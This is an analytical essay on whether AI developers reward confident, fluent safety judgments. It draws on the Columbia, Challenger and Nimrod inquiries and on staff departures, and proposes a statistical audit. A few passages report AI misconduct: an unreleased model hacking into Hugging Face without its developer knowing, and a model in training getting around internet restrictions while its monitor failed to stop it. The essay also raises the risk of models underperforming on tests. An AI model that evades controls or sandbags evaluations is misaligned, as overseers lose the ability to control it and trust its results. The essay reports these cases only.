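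Engineers saw the impact on film the day after launch. The Debris Assessment Team, a group from NASA and its contractors, estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. Engineers had checked Crater against test pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 1,200 cubic inches, about 400 times the size of the largest test piece.

Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the tiles on the shuttle's underside, which would have exposed the aluminum beneath to extreme heat. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage from small test pieces and did not account for the tiles' denser lower layer. But nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger.

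For the panels on the wing's front edge, the part that had failed, the analysts used a similar model that engineers had calibrated with ice. It predicted a hole at impact angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam hit the front edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not break through. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the panels.

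The team wanted photographs of the wing. Rodney Rocha, its co-chair from NASA, warned that without them the answers could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Staff pursued images through three routes. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, ended these efforts after several managers told her they had no "requirement" for pictures. She did not ask the engineers analyzing the strike. She also doubted that anyone could repair damage in orbit, which made photographs seem less useful.

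The engineers then learned that they would have to show a "mandatory" need for the images, but they needed those images to prove that the wing might be dangerously damaged. The board concluded that NASA had reversed the burden of proof, since people running a hazardous operation should have to show that it is safe.

Over the next day, the doubt lost detail at each step:

| Stage | What became of the doubt |
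|---|---|
| Engineers' meeting, January 23 | The team considered adding a slide to ask for images and dropped the idea. |
| Briefing to a mid-level manager, January 24, 7 a.m. | In 40 minutes, the engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that they were using Crater far outside its tested range. They concluded that their analysis showed no threat to the flight. |
| Mission Management Team, 8 a.m. | The manager, Don McCormack, gave a summary of about three minutes without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but not the mismatch in size. Ham restated the conclusion as no safety issue for the flight. |
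| Official minutes | The minutes contain nothing about the foam. |

One of the engineers' slides has become a standard example of bad technical communication. Its title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", sounds like good news about the tiles. The last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, an early upper estimate, compared with 3 cubic inches for the test pieces. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 simple sentences. He also found that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board. He proposed retitling it "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

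The board criticized NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical papers. According to Tufte's *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, a second review group agreed in 2005. The IEEE Professional Communication Society's *Engineering by PowerPoint* replies that people can use slides poorly, as they can any tool. Better slides might not have helped much here, because McCormack didn't show the slides at the 8 a.m. meeting.

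The slide was hard to follow, and its title expressed confidence that its contents did not support. The account became fluent only when McCormack and Ham reduced it to a few spoken sentences. Someone looking for the same problem elsewhere would learn more by comparing successive versions of a safety judgment than by assessing how well the last one is written.

Calvin Schomburg, a confident tile expert with close ties to the shuttle's managers, also had a large influence. He wrote early on that the strike "should not be a problem". Managers treated him as an authority on the whole heat shield, although he was not an expert on the front-edge panels. The board found that they accepted his word but required data from engineers with less standing. This resembles the weight-guessing experiments, in which people who could not check an adviser followed the confident one. But Schomburg also had status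 and a good reputation, and we can't tell from the record how much his confident manner added to his influence.

Schedule pressure is a strong rival explanation. If the foam was dangerous, NASA would have had to delay its next mission, which Ham was due to help manage, and possibly a space station deadline. Ham could evidently recognize a weak argument. During the flight she reread NASA's argument for continuing to fly after an earlier loss of foam, and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". The schedule and past flights explain better than persuasive writing does why she kept treating foam as a maintenance problem.

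### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

The Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech to the nuclear industry that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Google DeepMind now requires before a broad release. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of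 Defence team, and the defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to search for hazards, and the safety case became paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. Haddon-Cave found that the company nevertheless gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, and that QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports.

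Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work on the Nimrod safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* argues that the document may have been worse than having none, because it gave false security and used up money that could have gone to managing the hazards. The same article quotes Lord Cullen, a judge who led several British disaster inquiries, who described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

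People took comfort from the existence of a long, formal and expensive document, and its fluency mattered little. If the independent adviser did not read the reports, good writing can't have persuaded the adviser. At the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference in 2013, Haddon-Cave described "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".

In the same speech, Haddon-Cave also listed funding cuts and major reorganization at the ministry between 2000 and 2005 as factors. The review's thirteenth chapter, reproduced as UKMAMS OBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*, adds that the ministry was increasingly giving industry work that uniformed staff had traditionally done. With fewer experts of its own, the ministry was less able to challenge a contractor's report, regardless of how it was written.

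### Challenger: a warning without enough numbers

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman asked what had caused management's "fantastic faith in the machinery".

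NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. Before Challenger, managers could point to 24 safe flights in a row, but this was weak evidence for their estimate, because a vehicle with a 1-in-100 risk of loss per flight would complete 24 flights safely 79% of the time.

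In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan complicated the story of careful engineers and overconfident managers. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because the forecast was colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence on a 34-person conference call. The worst gas leak past a seal had occurred on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, but gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F.

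Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he had no data to quantify the danger. "I knew it was away from goodness in the current data base," he said. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion, where a senior executive urged his fellow managers to think like managers instead of engineers. The managers then withdrew the recommendation to delay the launch.

Vaughan argued that the managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. They applied its engineers' usual standards, which required numbers to support a technical claim. The warning was weak by those standards, so the demand for rigor helped to silence it. But nobody had to prove with equal rigor that the seals would work in the cold. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noticed the same imbalance in both shuttle accidents, in which managers asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe.

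Insisting on numbers to protect safety judgments from smooth talk can exclude valid concerns. Boisjoly's unease was justified, but he could not express it as a probability, so a reviewer who accepted only quantified claims would have rejected it.

Better numbers were available, however. The presidential commission later looked at all the earlier flights with data, including those without damage, which the engineers had left off their charts. Heat had damaged O-rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, damage would fall on all four cold flights by chance only about once in 300 times. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose its dividing line after the accident. Even so, the Challenger engineers who were right needed to present their case more fluently, and one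 clear chart might have changed the decision.

### How doubts fade without anyone lying

Vaughan called the longer process behind the accident the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from the design after it has caused no disaster, and each acceptance makes the next one easier. The shuttle's designers expected neither damaged O-rings nor dangerous foam strikes. After the first incidents, engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the damage, and later incidents seemed normal. The Columbia board compared the range of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband". When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the problem a lower priority than they had given similar losses. Many reasonable decisions can add up to an unjustified one in this way, even without a single persuasive person.

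Vaughan used the term structural secrecy for how hierarchy, specialization and rules keep people from learning what their colleagues know, even if nobody hides anything. Cutting a 40-minute briefing to three minutes is an example. McCormack had a crowded agenda and did mention uncertainty, but Ham still could not learn from him that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests. An executive who reads a two-page summary of a long report on an AI model is in a similar position.

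Lee Clarke, another sociologist, studied plans for events that organizations have hardly ever faced, such as cleaning up huge oil spills and evacuating areas around nuclear plants. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he called many of these plans fantasy documents. They were based on too little experience to guide action well, but they persuaded outsiders, and often the people who wrote them, that the organization had the danger under control. Risk reports about AI catastrophes have a similar weakness, because nobody has a track record with such events. This weakness does not make the reports fantasies. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened protections, and a purely symbolic document would not have had that kind of practical consequence.

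In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander describe safety work that makes people more confident even though it could not have revealed a problem. An investigator can apply their idea by asking what result would have changed someone's mind. Probably no result would have done so in the Nimrod's safety case, because those involved already thought the aircraft was safe. Photographs of Columbia's wing could have changed minds, and so could the new test that OpenAI built when it distrusted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

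The best-known study of who rises in an organization is *Moral Mazes* (1988), for which sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers in large American companies. He found that above a certain level, where most candidates were competent, promotion depended heavily on having a powerful patron, fitting in and presenting oneself well. Successful managers were skilled at using language that kept their options open. They also tended to change posts before their mistakes came to light, leaving their successors to take the blame.

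If AI developers work the same way, an analyst could be promoted for a confident safety judgment long before anyone discovers it was wrong. But Jackall interviewed and observed people at a few companies in the 1980s, and did not measure whether fluent managers rose faster than equally able colleagues. He also described people who avoided firm positions, which fits a reward for pleasing superiors, as in Prendergast's model of yes-men, at least as well as a reward for sounding sure.

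### Selected disasters and the view from afterwards

Investigators study disasters, which can mislead them about what causes accidents. Suppose managers overruled someone's doubt before 80% of shuttle flights. If two flights were lost, there would be a 64% chance that investigators would find an overruled doubt before both, even if overruling doubts had no effect on safety. To show an effect, researchers would need to know how often managers overruled similar doubts before flights that ended well. The official reports were not designed to measure this.

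Knowing the outcome also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who didn't know it did, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. The Columbia board was aware of this problem and noted that safe flights had followed many earlier foam strikes, so engineers received mixed signals. Feynman had compared flying the shuttle with known faults to Russian roulette, and the board replied that the resemblance was apparent only in hindsight.

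The engineers' warnings about Columbia were less clear than they seem now. Rocha worried mainly about the area around the landing gear, although his messages also named the front-edge panels. Engineers at another NASA center simulated a landing with two flat tires and did not consider that the shuttle might break up. On January 26, after talking to analysts at Boeing, Rocha wrote that the last damage scenario posed no threat to the flight. The next day, a manager asked him and several other engineers whether they agreed that the strike as a whole posed no threat, and they all said yes. Even if Ham had listened to them more carefully that day, she could still have been reassured.

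A reviewer could have objected to some faults without predicting an accident. The foam was far outside Crater's tested range before anyone knew that the wing had failed, and the Nimrod's hazards were still open when BAE Systems handed over its work. Such faults are the most useful part of the record for judging an AI developer, because an investigator can look for similar ones in a safety judgment before anyone knows its outcome.

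These cases reveal little about unnecessary delays, because governments rarely hold inquiries into them. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts, and the accident reports don't establish whether every such delay was justified. The three inquiries don't rule out that confident warnings can mislead an organization as badly as confident reassurance.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

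Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI developers are repeating the mistakes of older industries. The title refers to a common measure of model performance, the area under a curve, and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. They list six lessons from past disasters that AI developers have not learned, of which three bear directly on safety judgments:

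- Organizations underestimate risk when information is scattered or assumptions are wrong. AI developers do this when they treat benchmark scores as proof of safety.
- Incentives for growth and speed override caution, for example when staff earn rewards for releases and safety reviewers have no veto.
- Staff suppress bad news, particularly when they have no solution to offer. In AI companies this can mean sidelining research on harms.

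Kroll and colleagues are also skeptical of documentation. A record of who decided what, and why, helps people trace a failure, but only if they use it while they are still making decisions. Writing it afterwards to satisfy a rule can become a ritual that hides risk. They point out that research hasn't yet settled whether the AI industry's many documentation schemes improve safety. Their evidence comes from past accidents and published research, so it can't show how common these problems are inside AI developers.

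These lessons may not transfer fully to AI. NASA's engineers could recognize a deviation because it violated the shuttle's design specification. AI developers have no comparable specification of everything a model should be unable to do, though the thresholds in a safety framework partly substitute for one. A competent inspection could have found that the Nimrod's hot pipes were close to its fuel system, but nobody can inspect a model equally well for a willingness to underperform on tests. Aviation experts also largely agree about what a crash is and how fires start, while AI experts disagree about which catastrophes are plausible.

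Kroll and colleagues would answer that AI is less exceptional than its developers believe, and that disasters usually come from hazards someone already knew about. But they set aside hypothetical future systems, and many of the hardest safety judgments at AI developers concern abilities no model has yet shown. The lessons about organizations seem to transfer better than those about engineering. Summaries lose detail and junior staff defer to senior staff whether the subject is shuttle foam or biology. The shuttle and Nimrod inquiries help much less with deciding what evidence would show that a new model is safe.

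Even lessons that transfer may be hard to apply. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating safety culture as something managers can install like an operating system, a comparison they take from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Culture grows out of an organization's history and distribution of power, and it affects which actions people see as legitimate. For instance, appointing an official critic changes little if colleagues see the criticism as a formality. Critics need information, protection and influence over the decision. NASA and the US nuclear regulator now have formal procedures for dissent, but these don't give critics influence by themselves.

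Kroll and colleagues think organizations can change. They cite the engineers who keep large websites running. Some of these engineers persuaded executives to agree in advance on how much failure would stop new releases. Executives can still override the limit, but doing so is difficult by design. This works partly because outages hurt the company itself. Kroll and colleagues argue that when caution conflicts with a company's interests, pressure has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

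NASA's experience shows how little a visible safety culture can achieve. After Challenger, the agency added boards, reviews and procedures, and the Columbia board found that these layers had helped create false confidence. It recommended an independent technical authority, which NASA later set up. During Columbia's last flight, NASA's offices were full of posters that read "If it's not safe, say so". Rocha quoted the slogan in an e-mail in which he called the refusal to seek images "bordering on irresponsible". He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

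## Finding out what an AI developer rewards

Investigators of the shuttle accidents could demand NASA's internal e-mails. Nobody outside an AI developer has had similar access to its promotion records, so most of the evidence on what these companies reward comes from former staff. Interview studies of the wider technology industry and scattered information about how companies grade employees help a little. Only one prominent account by a former employee deals directly with promotion, and it partly contradicts the idea that confident, fluent speakers get promoted.

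### One engineer's view of promotion at OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a co-founder of the software company Segment, worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), a blog post published three weeks after he left, he called the company "very meritocratic" and wrote that it had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. Many very competent leaders, he wrote, "weren't very good at things like presenting at all-hands or political maneuvering", and he thought such skills mattered less at OpenAI than they might elsewhere.

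If he is right, OpenAI was not simply promoting its best speakers. But French-Owen worked on a product, where weak ideas fail quickly because a prototype either runs or it doesn't. He wrote that "code wins" at OpenAI, meaning that the team planning to do the work usually makes the decision, without a central committee. Safety judgments can rarely be tested as quickly as a prototype, and in the weight-guessing experiments confidence was most persuasive under those conditions.

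Other details in the post suggest that OpenAI's managers had little evidence for judging their staff. The company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in French-Owen's year there, and by the end he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, so for most staff a manager had at most a year of work at the company to judge. He added in a footnote that OpenAI was hiring more senior leaders from outside. He welcomed this, but colleagues haven't seen an outsider's past judgments and may have to rely more on the impression the person makes.

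Someone who presents badly can still write fluently. Nearly all communication at OpenAI took place on the messaging service Slack, where executives regularly joined in, so a short, confident message could reach them without a presentation. It is also hard to know what "good ideas" means in practice, because an idea may seem better when a persuasive person explains it.

French-Owen's motives deserve as much scrutiny as those of OpenAI's critics. In his post, he thanked several managers by name and wrote that the work might draw him back, which gave him a reason to be kind. He didn't mention whether he held shares. But he also criticized OpenAI for publishing too little of its safety work.

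Engineering Leadership, a newsletter for engineering managers, reports that OpenAI relies heavily on personal networks in hiring, especially for leadership roles. This could protect the company against bluffers, because former colleagues know far more about how often a candidate is right than an interviewer can learn in an hour. But networks can also favor people with powerful friends, as Jackall found among corporate managers in the 1980s.

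### The resignation of a safety report writer

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the fall of 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, he is not a programmer, and his team turned the work of technical staff into documents that outsiders could follow. Much of his job was making OpenAI's safety judgments read well, so he was unusually well placed to notice if good writing was hiding weak evidence.

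He complained mainly about haste. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but he thought this method no longer worked because failures grow with the models' abilities.

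Robinson believes Silicon Valley succeeded through extreme self-belief but that its culture lacks the humility dangerous technology calls for, according to the summary in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Of these critics, he comes closest to the worry about rewards for confidence. But his criticism doesn't establish how OpenAI treats individuals, because a company can be too sure that it will fix problems later without promoting the analysts who sound most confident.

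He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in the financial system. An auditor could easily check staff résumés for such experience. The company has thousands of employees, so he may just not have met the people who have it. But if none of them sat on the review panels, the panels had no members who had seen a document like the Nimrod's safety case fail.

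Recent incidents support Robinson's complaint about care. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. After OpenAI strengthened its controls, a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down, as it was designed to do. These were failures of technical controls, and nothing in 爱范儿's account suggests that a persuasive memo caused them.

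OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. The same week, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests, so it doesn't always put speed first. In its reply, OpenAI described its controls but not its culture or whom it promotes.

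### Departures over competition, resources and haste

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how far an alarming account can spread. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. By the next day his post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

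Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning before and received far less attention than the post did. New evidence about the danger can't easily explain the difference. Timing, wording, luck and the author's position might all have mattered, but one post isn't enough to separate their effects.

Coxon gained this public attention after he resigned, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic rewards. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the two companies care more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. This supports competition as an explanation for poor safety judgments. Public attention could still give employees who stay more influence. French-Owen wrote that OpenAI pays close attention to Twitter,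 now X, and that someone there tends to see and consider viral posts about the company. An auditor could test this by checking whether employees are invited to more executive meetings after their posts spread widely.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 because the company had announced an agreement with the Pentagon before properly defining the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She wrote in posts quoted by Michigan Public (2026) that these limits "deserved more deliberation than they got". She described the process as rushed but expressed respect for Sam Altman and the team.

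The teams involved in the best-known departures of 2024 no longer exist in the same form. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team for controlling AI smarter than humans, wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that it received only about 1% to 2%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained. Both men were describing a company that put products first, and neither complaint depends on how well its safety reports were written.

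A dispute over OpenAI's economic research bears more directly on which accounts a developer wants. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that his team was turning from research towards advocacy for the company. People familiar with the work told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about economic harm, such as job losses. OpenAI disputed this and said it had broadened the team's work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

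If Cunningham was right, OpenAI favored conclusions it liked, however well or badly they were argued. That is more like rewarding Prendergast's yes-men than rewarding fluency. Cunningham's account also concerned research on jobs, and a company might treat reports on dangerous capabilities differently.

### What interviews with technology workers add

Researchers can rely less on famous departures by interviewing ordinary staff. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) studied workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development at technology companies. These workers had to win support for practices that their companies had endorsed in principle but often didn't follow.

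Product launches took priority over ethics, companies rewarded results they could measure, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics work depended on. People who raised concerns therefore took personal risks, which were greater for those from marginalized backgrounds.

These findings suggest why persuasive people might gain influence even if managers don't care about style. When product teams don't have to follow an ethics worker's advice, the work gets done only if the worker can persuade them. Managers who reward results will therefore also reward persuasion. This is an inference from the study, whose interviewees mostly dealt with ethics in ordinary products, not with catastrophic risks.

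Turnover and reorganization also make it harder to judge people by their track records. Gizmodo lists safety leaders who left OpenAI between 2024 and 2026 and teams the company dissolved. Joshua Achiam, who had led one of those teams, and Johannes Heidecke, another safety leader, left within days of each other. If the person who made a safety judgment and the manager who approved it have both left before anyone learns whether it was right, a promotion committee has little except impressions to judge by.

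Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed the ethical concerns of 115 people who build software and interviewed 21 of them. Company incentives and personal insecurity, such as depending on an employer for a visa, limited what they could do about their concerns. Someone who stays silent in a meeting may therefore be unable to risk objecting, and an observer could easily mistake that silence for agreement with a confident speaker.

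### What companies publish about promotion

Since changing its review system in 2022, Google has graded employees on "impact", on a scale from "not enough impact" to "transformative impact". Meta told staff in late 2025 that their 2026 reviews would also count "AI-driven impact". Employees usually have to explain their impact to someone, so a fluent account may still help them, even though these criteria seem to favor results over talk.

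Michael Lynch, a former Google engineer, wrote in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018) that committees of people who had never met him decided whether to promote him by reading a file. He had spent much of his time fixing an old system, and the committee wanted clearer proof of what the fixes had achieved. He then began avoiding useful work that he couldn't easily show to a committee. Lynch's problem was mainly that maintenance left little measurable evidence, and Google has since changed its process. Still, his experience suggests that a rule about results can become partly a test of how well people describe them.

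A safety analyst may find impact even harder to demonstrate. A report that clears a model for launch or stops the launch has a visible result. Concluding that the evidence is too weak to support either decision may look like a failure to deliver, even when it is the most accurate judgment.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published its criteria for promoting safety staff. Engineering Leadership says that OpenAI's approach to performance management is intentionally different from that of many large technology companies, so Google's rules are a poor guide to OpenAI's. Anthropic has said in advertisements for research jobs that "we greatly value communication skills". This is a sensible requirement for collaborative research, and it concerns hiring, not promotion. But it may keep out people who explain themselves badly, which would make a later reward for fluency harder to detect.

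### Why public accounts are a biased sample

People who leave and speak publicly differ from those who stay. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees think it rewards smooth talkers. If 5% of them leave and write about the company, and 1% of the other 800 do the same, the public will see ten accounts with this complaint and eight without it. More than half the published accounts will contain a complaint that only a fifth of the staff agree with.

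Sources can also be biased in the developer's favor. Current employees may fear for their jobs, and former ones may want to return or need a reference. Journalists can quote an articulate person more easily than someone who struggles to explain what went wrong, so the public record of whether AI developers favor fluent people comes largely from fluent people.

Employees with shares lose money if bad news lowers the company's value, and former employees often keep their shares. After Robinson's essay appeared, some readers demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Others replied that being rich enough to speak freely doesn't make what someone says false. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares vested, which meant giving them up. That is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still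 be wrong about how close a catastrophe is.

Confidentiality also limits what people can reveal. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement that barred him from criticizing it, risking shares he valued at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after journalists reported on them. Former staff must still protect trade secrets and colleagues' personal information, so even candid ones can't publish the promotion files that would help most.

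Insiders absorb a company's assumptions along with its facts. Josh Marshall raised this possibility about Robinson in Talking Points Memo, but still considered him a useful witness because Robinson had arrived in 2023 skeptical of both AI enthusiasts and those predicting catastrophe. French-Owen might likewise have learned at OpenAI to regard its habits as meritocratic. Neither alarming nor reassuring accounts can replace a comparison of the company's own records.

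### How to audit a developer's rewards

An auditor, or an insider with permission, can check in six steps whether a developer rewards fluency. Written permission matters because insiders can lose their jobs over how they handle sensitive information. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of such information.

1. **List everyone eligible.** Include all the people who drafted or reviewed safety judgments over about three years, even if they left or never sought promotion. Starting with the promoted staff would repeat the mistake of studying only disasters.
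2. **Record what each person received.** Collect promotion dates, changes in level and pay, speaking slots in front of executives, and authorship of system cards and risk reports. Note who assigned each slot, because some jobs require presentations and the slot is then a duty more than a reward.
3. **Gather earlier work.** Use documents from before each promotion. Promoted people may get better editors and more prominent topics, so later documents could make an effect of promotion look like its cause.
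4. **Rate the documents blind.** Ask people outside the company to score fluency and expressed confidence without knowing who wrote each document or what happened to the author.
5. **Measure accuracy separately.** Score the authors' forecasts against what later happened.
6. **Compare people with similar accuracy.** Check whether the more fluent or confident among them advanced faster.

The raters need separate scales for fluency and expressed confidence. At least three raters should score each document, and the auditor should check how closely they agree. Raters may find a text clearer when they like its conclusion, so the auditor can include similar numbers of alarming and reassuring documents and, where possible, remove the conclusion before anyone rates the prose.

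AI writing tools make it harder to judge authors by their documents, as they did on the freelance website. Early drafts are better evidence, and recordings of meetings are better still. If one group rates a recording and another rates its transcript, the difference between their ratings shows how much the speaker's delivery adds to the effect of the words.

To measure staff's accuracy, the auditor needs questions that will have clear answers within months, such as whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within 30 days, or whether beginners will do better in a laboratory study with the model's help. Staff should write down a probability before the answer is known. If they are asked afterwards what they had expected, they may misremember in their own favor, as Huffman and colleagues found that managers did.

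The Brier score is a simple way to grade such forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. Lower is better. Take the earlier example of twenty models, four of which help beginners:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1% for every model | 0.196 |
| 20% for every model | 0.160 |
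| 70% for the four dangerous models, 10% for the rest | 0.026 |

The third analyst scores best by identifying the dangerous models. But an auditor would need about 140 resolved forecasts from each of the first two analysts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, assuming 20% of models are dangerous and the cases are independent. Few safety analysts will have that many, so luck will greatly affect their individual scores. An auditor should compare groups of people and should never rank one analyst above another based on a handful of forecasts.

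Forecasts can also be scored only on questions that eventually get answered. Someone may predict safeguard failures well and still misjudge whether a future model could escape human control. Independent experts can partly help by grading the reasoning behind judgments that can't yet be checked, though they too may prefer a well-written argument.

### Telling a reward for fluency from its rivals

The auditor should also record whether each document was alarming or reassuring, whether it agreed with the manager's known view, and whether its author's work contributed to a launch. These details help the auditor distinguish between possible reasons for a reward.

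| Pattern among people with similar accuracy | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Fluent or confident authors advance faster, whether they warn or reassure | A reward for fluency or confidence |
| Authors of reassuring documents advance faster, however well they write | Commercial pressure |
| Authors who agreed with their manager advance faster | A reward for conformity |
| People whose work led to a launch advance faster | A reward for shipping products |

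More than one pattern may appear. If fluent authors advance faster only when they are reassuring, the company probably rewards persuasive support for its commercial plans. The auditor would miss this if they examined fluency and commercial pressure separately.

Even a clear link between fluency and promotion wouldn't prove that the company had made a mistake, because clear writing may reflect clear thinking that the forecasts didn't measure. The evidence of a mistake would be stronger if expressed confidence predicted promotion but accuracy didn't.

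### How many people the audit needs

A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately:

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.842) / artanh(*r*))² + 3

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, puts correlations on a scale where their random error is roughly constant. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real link. The 0.842 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real link of the stated size.

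For *r* = 0.35, artanh(*r*) is 0.365. Dividing 2.802 by 0.365 and squaring the result gives about 59, and adding 3 gives 62 people.

| True correlation between fluency and speed of promotion | Share of above-median writers who advance faster than the median | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 29 |
| 0.35 | 61% | 62 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 194 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 783 |

The figures in the middle column apply if both measures follow a normal distribution. They show that a correlation of 0.2 could greatly affect people's careers, but an auditor would need data on nearly 200 employees to detect it reliably.

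Most safety teams are too small for this test. With 12 people, an auditor would detect a true correlation of 0.35 only about one time in five. An observed correlation of 0.35 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.77, which is compatible with anything from a mild penalty for fluency to a strong reward. Finding no significant link in such a team would therefore not clear the company. Collecting ten documents from each person would make the fluency ratings more reliable, but the sample would still be 12 people.

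Realistic data require even larger samples. If the blind ratings have a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of their variation reflects real differences, a true correlation of 0.35 will look like 0.29, and detecting it will require about 90 people. Recording only whether someone was promoted also loses information. If a fifth of staff were promoted, detecting the same underlying correlation would require about 130 people even with perfect ratings, so it is better to record how quickly each person advanced.

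Hiring can also hide a reward. Suppose a company hires only good communicators, so that fluency varies half as much among its staff as among applicants. A correlation of 0.35 across the wider group would shrink to about 0.18 inside the company. The auditor might conclude that fluency hardly matters there, even though the company had rewarded it mainly by hiring fluent people.

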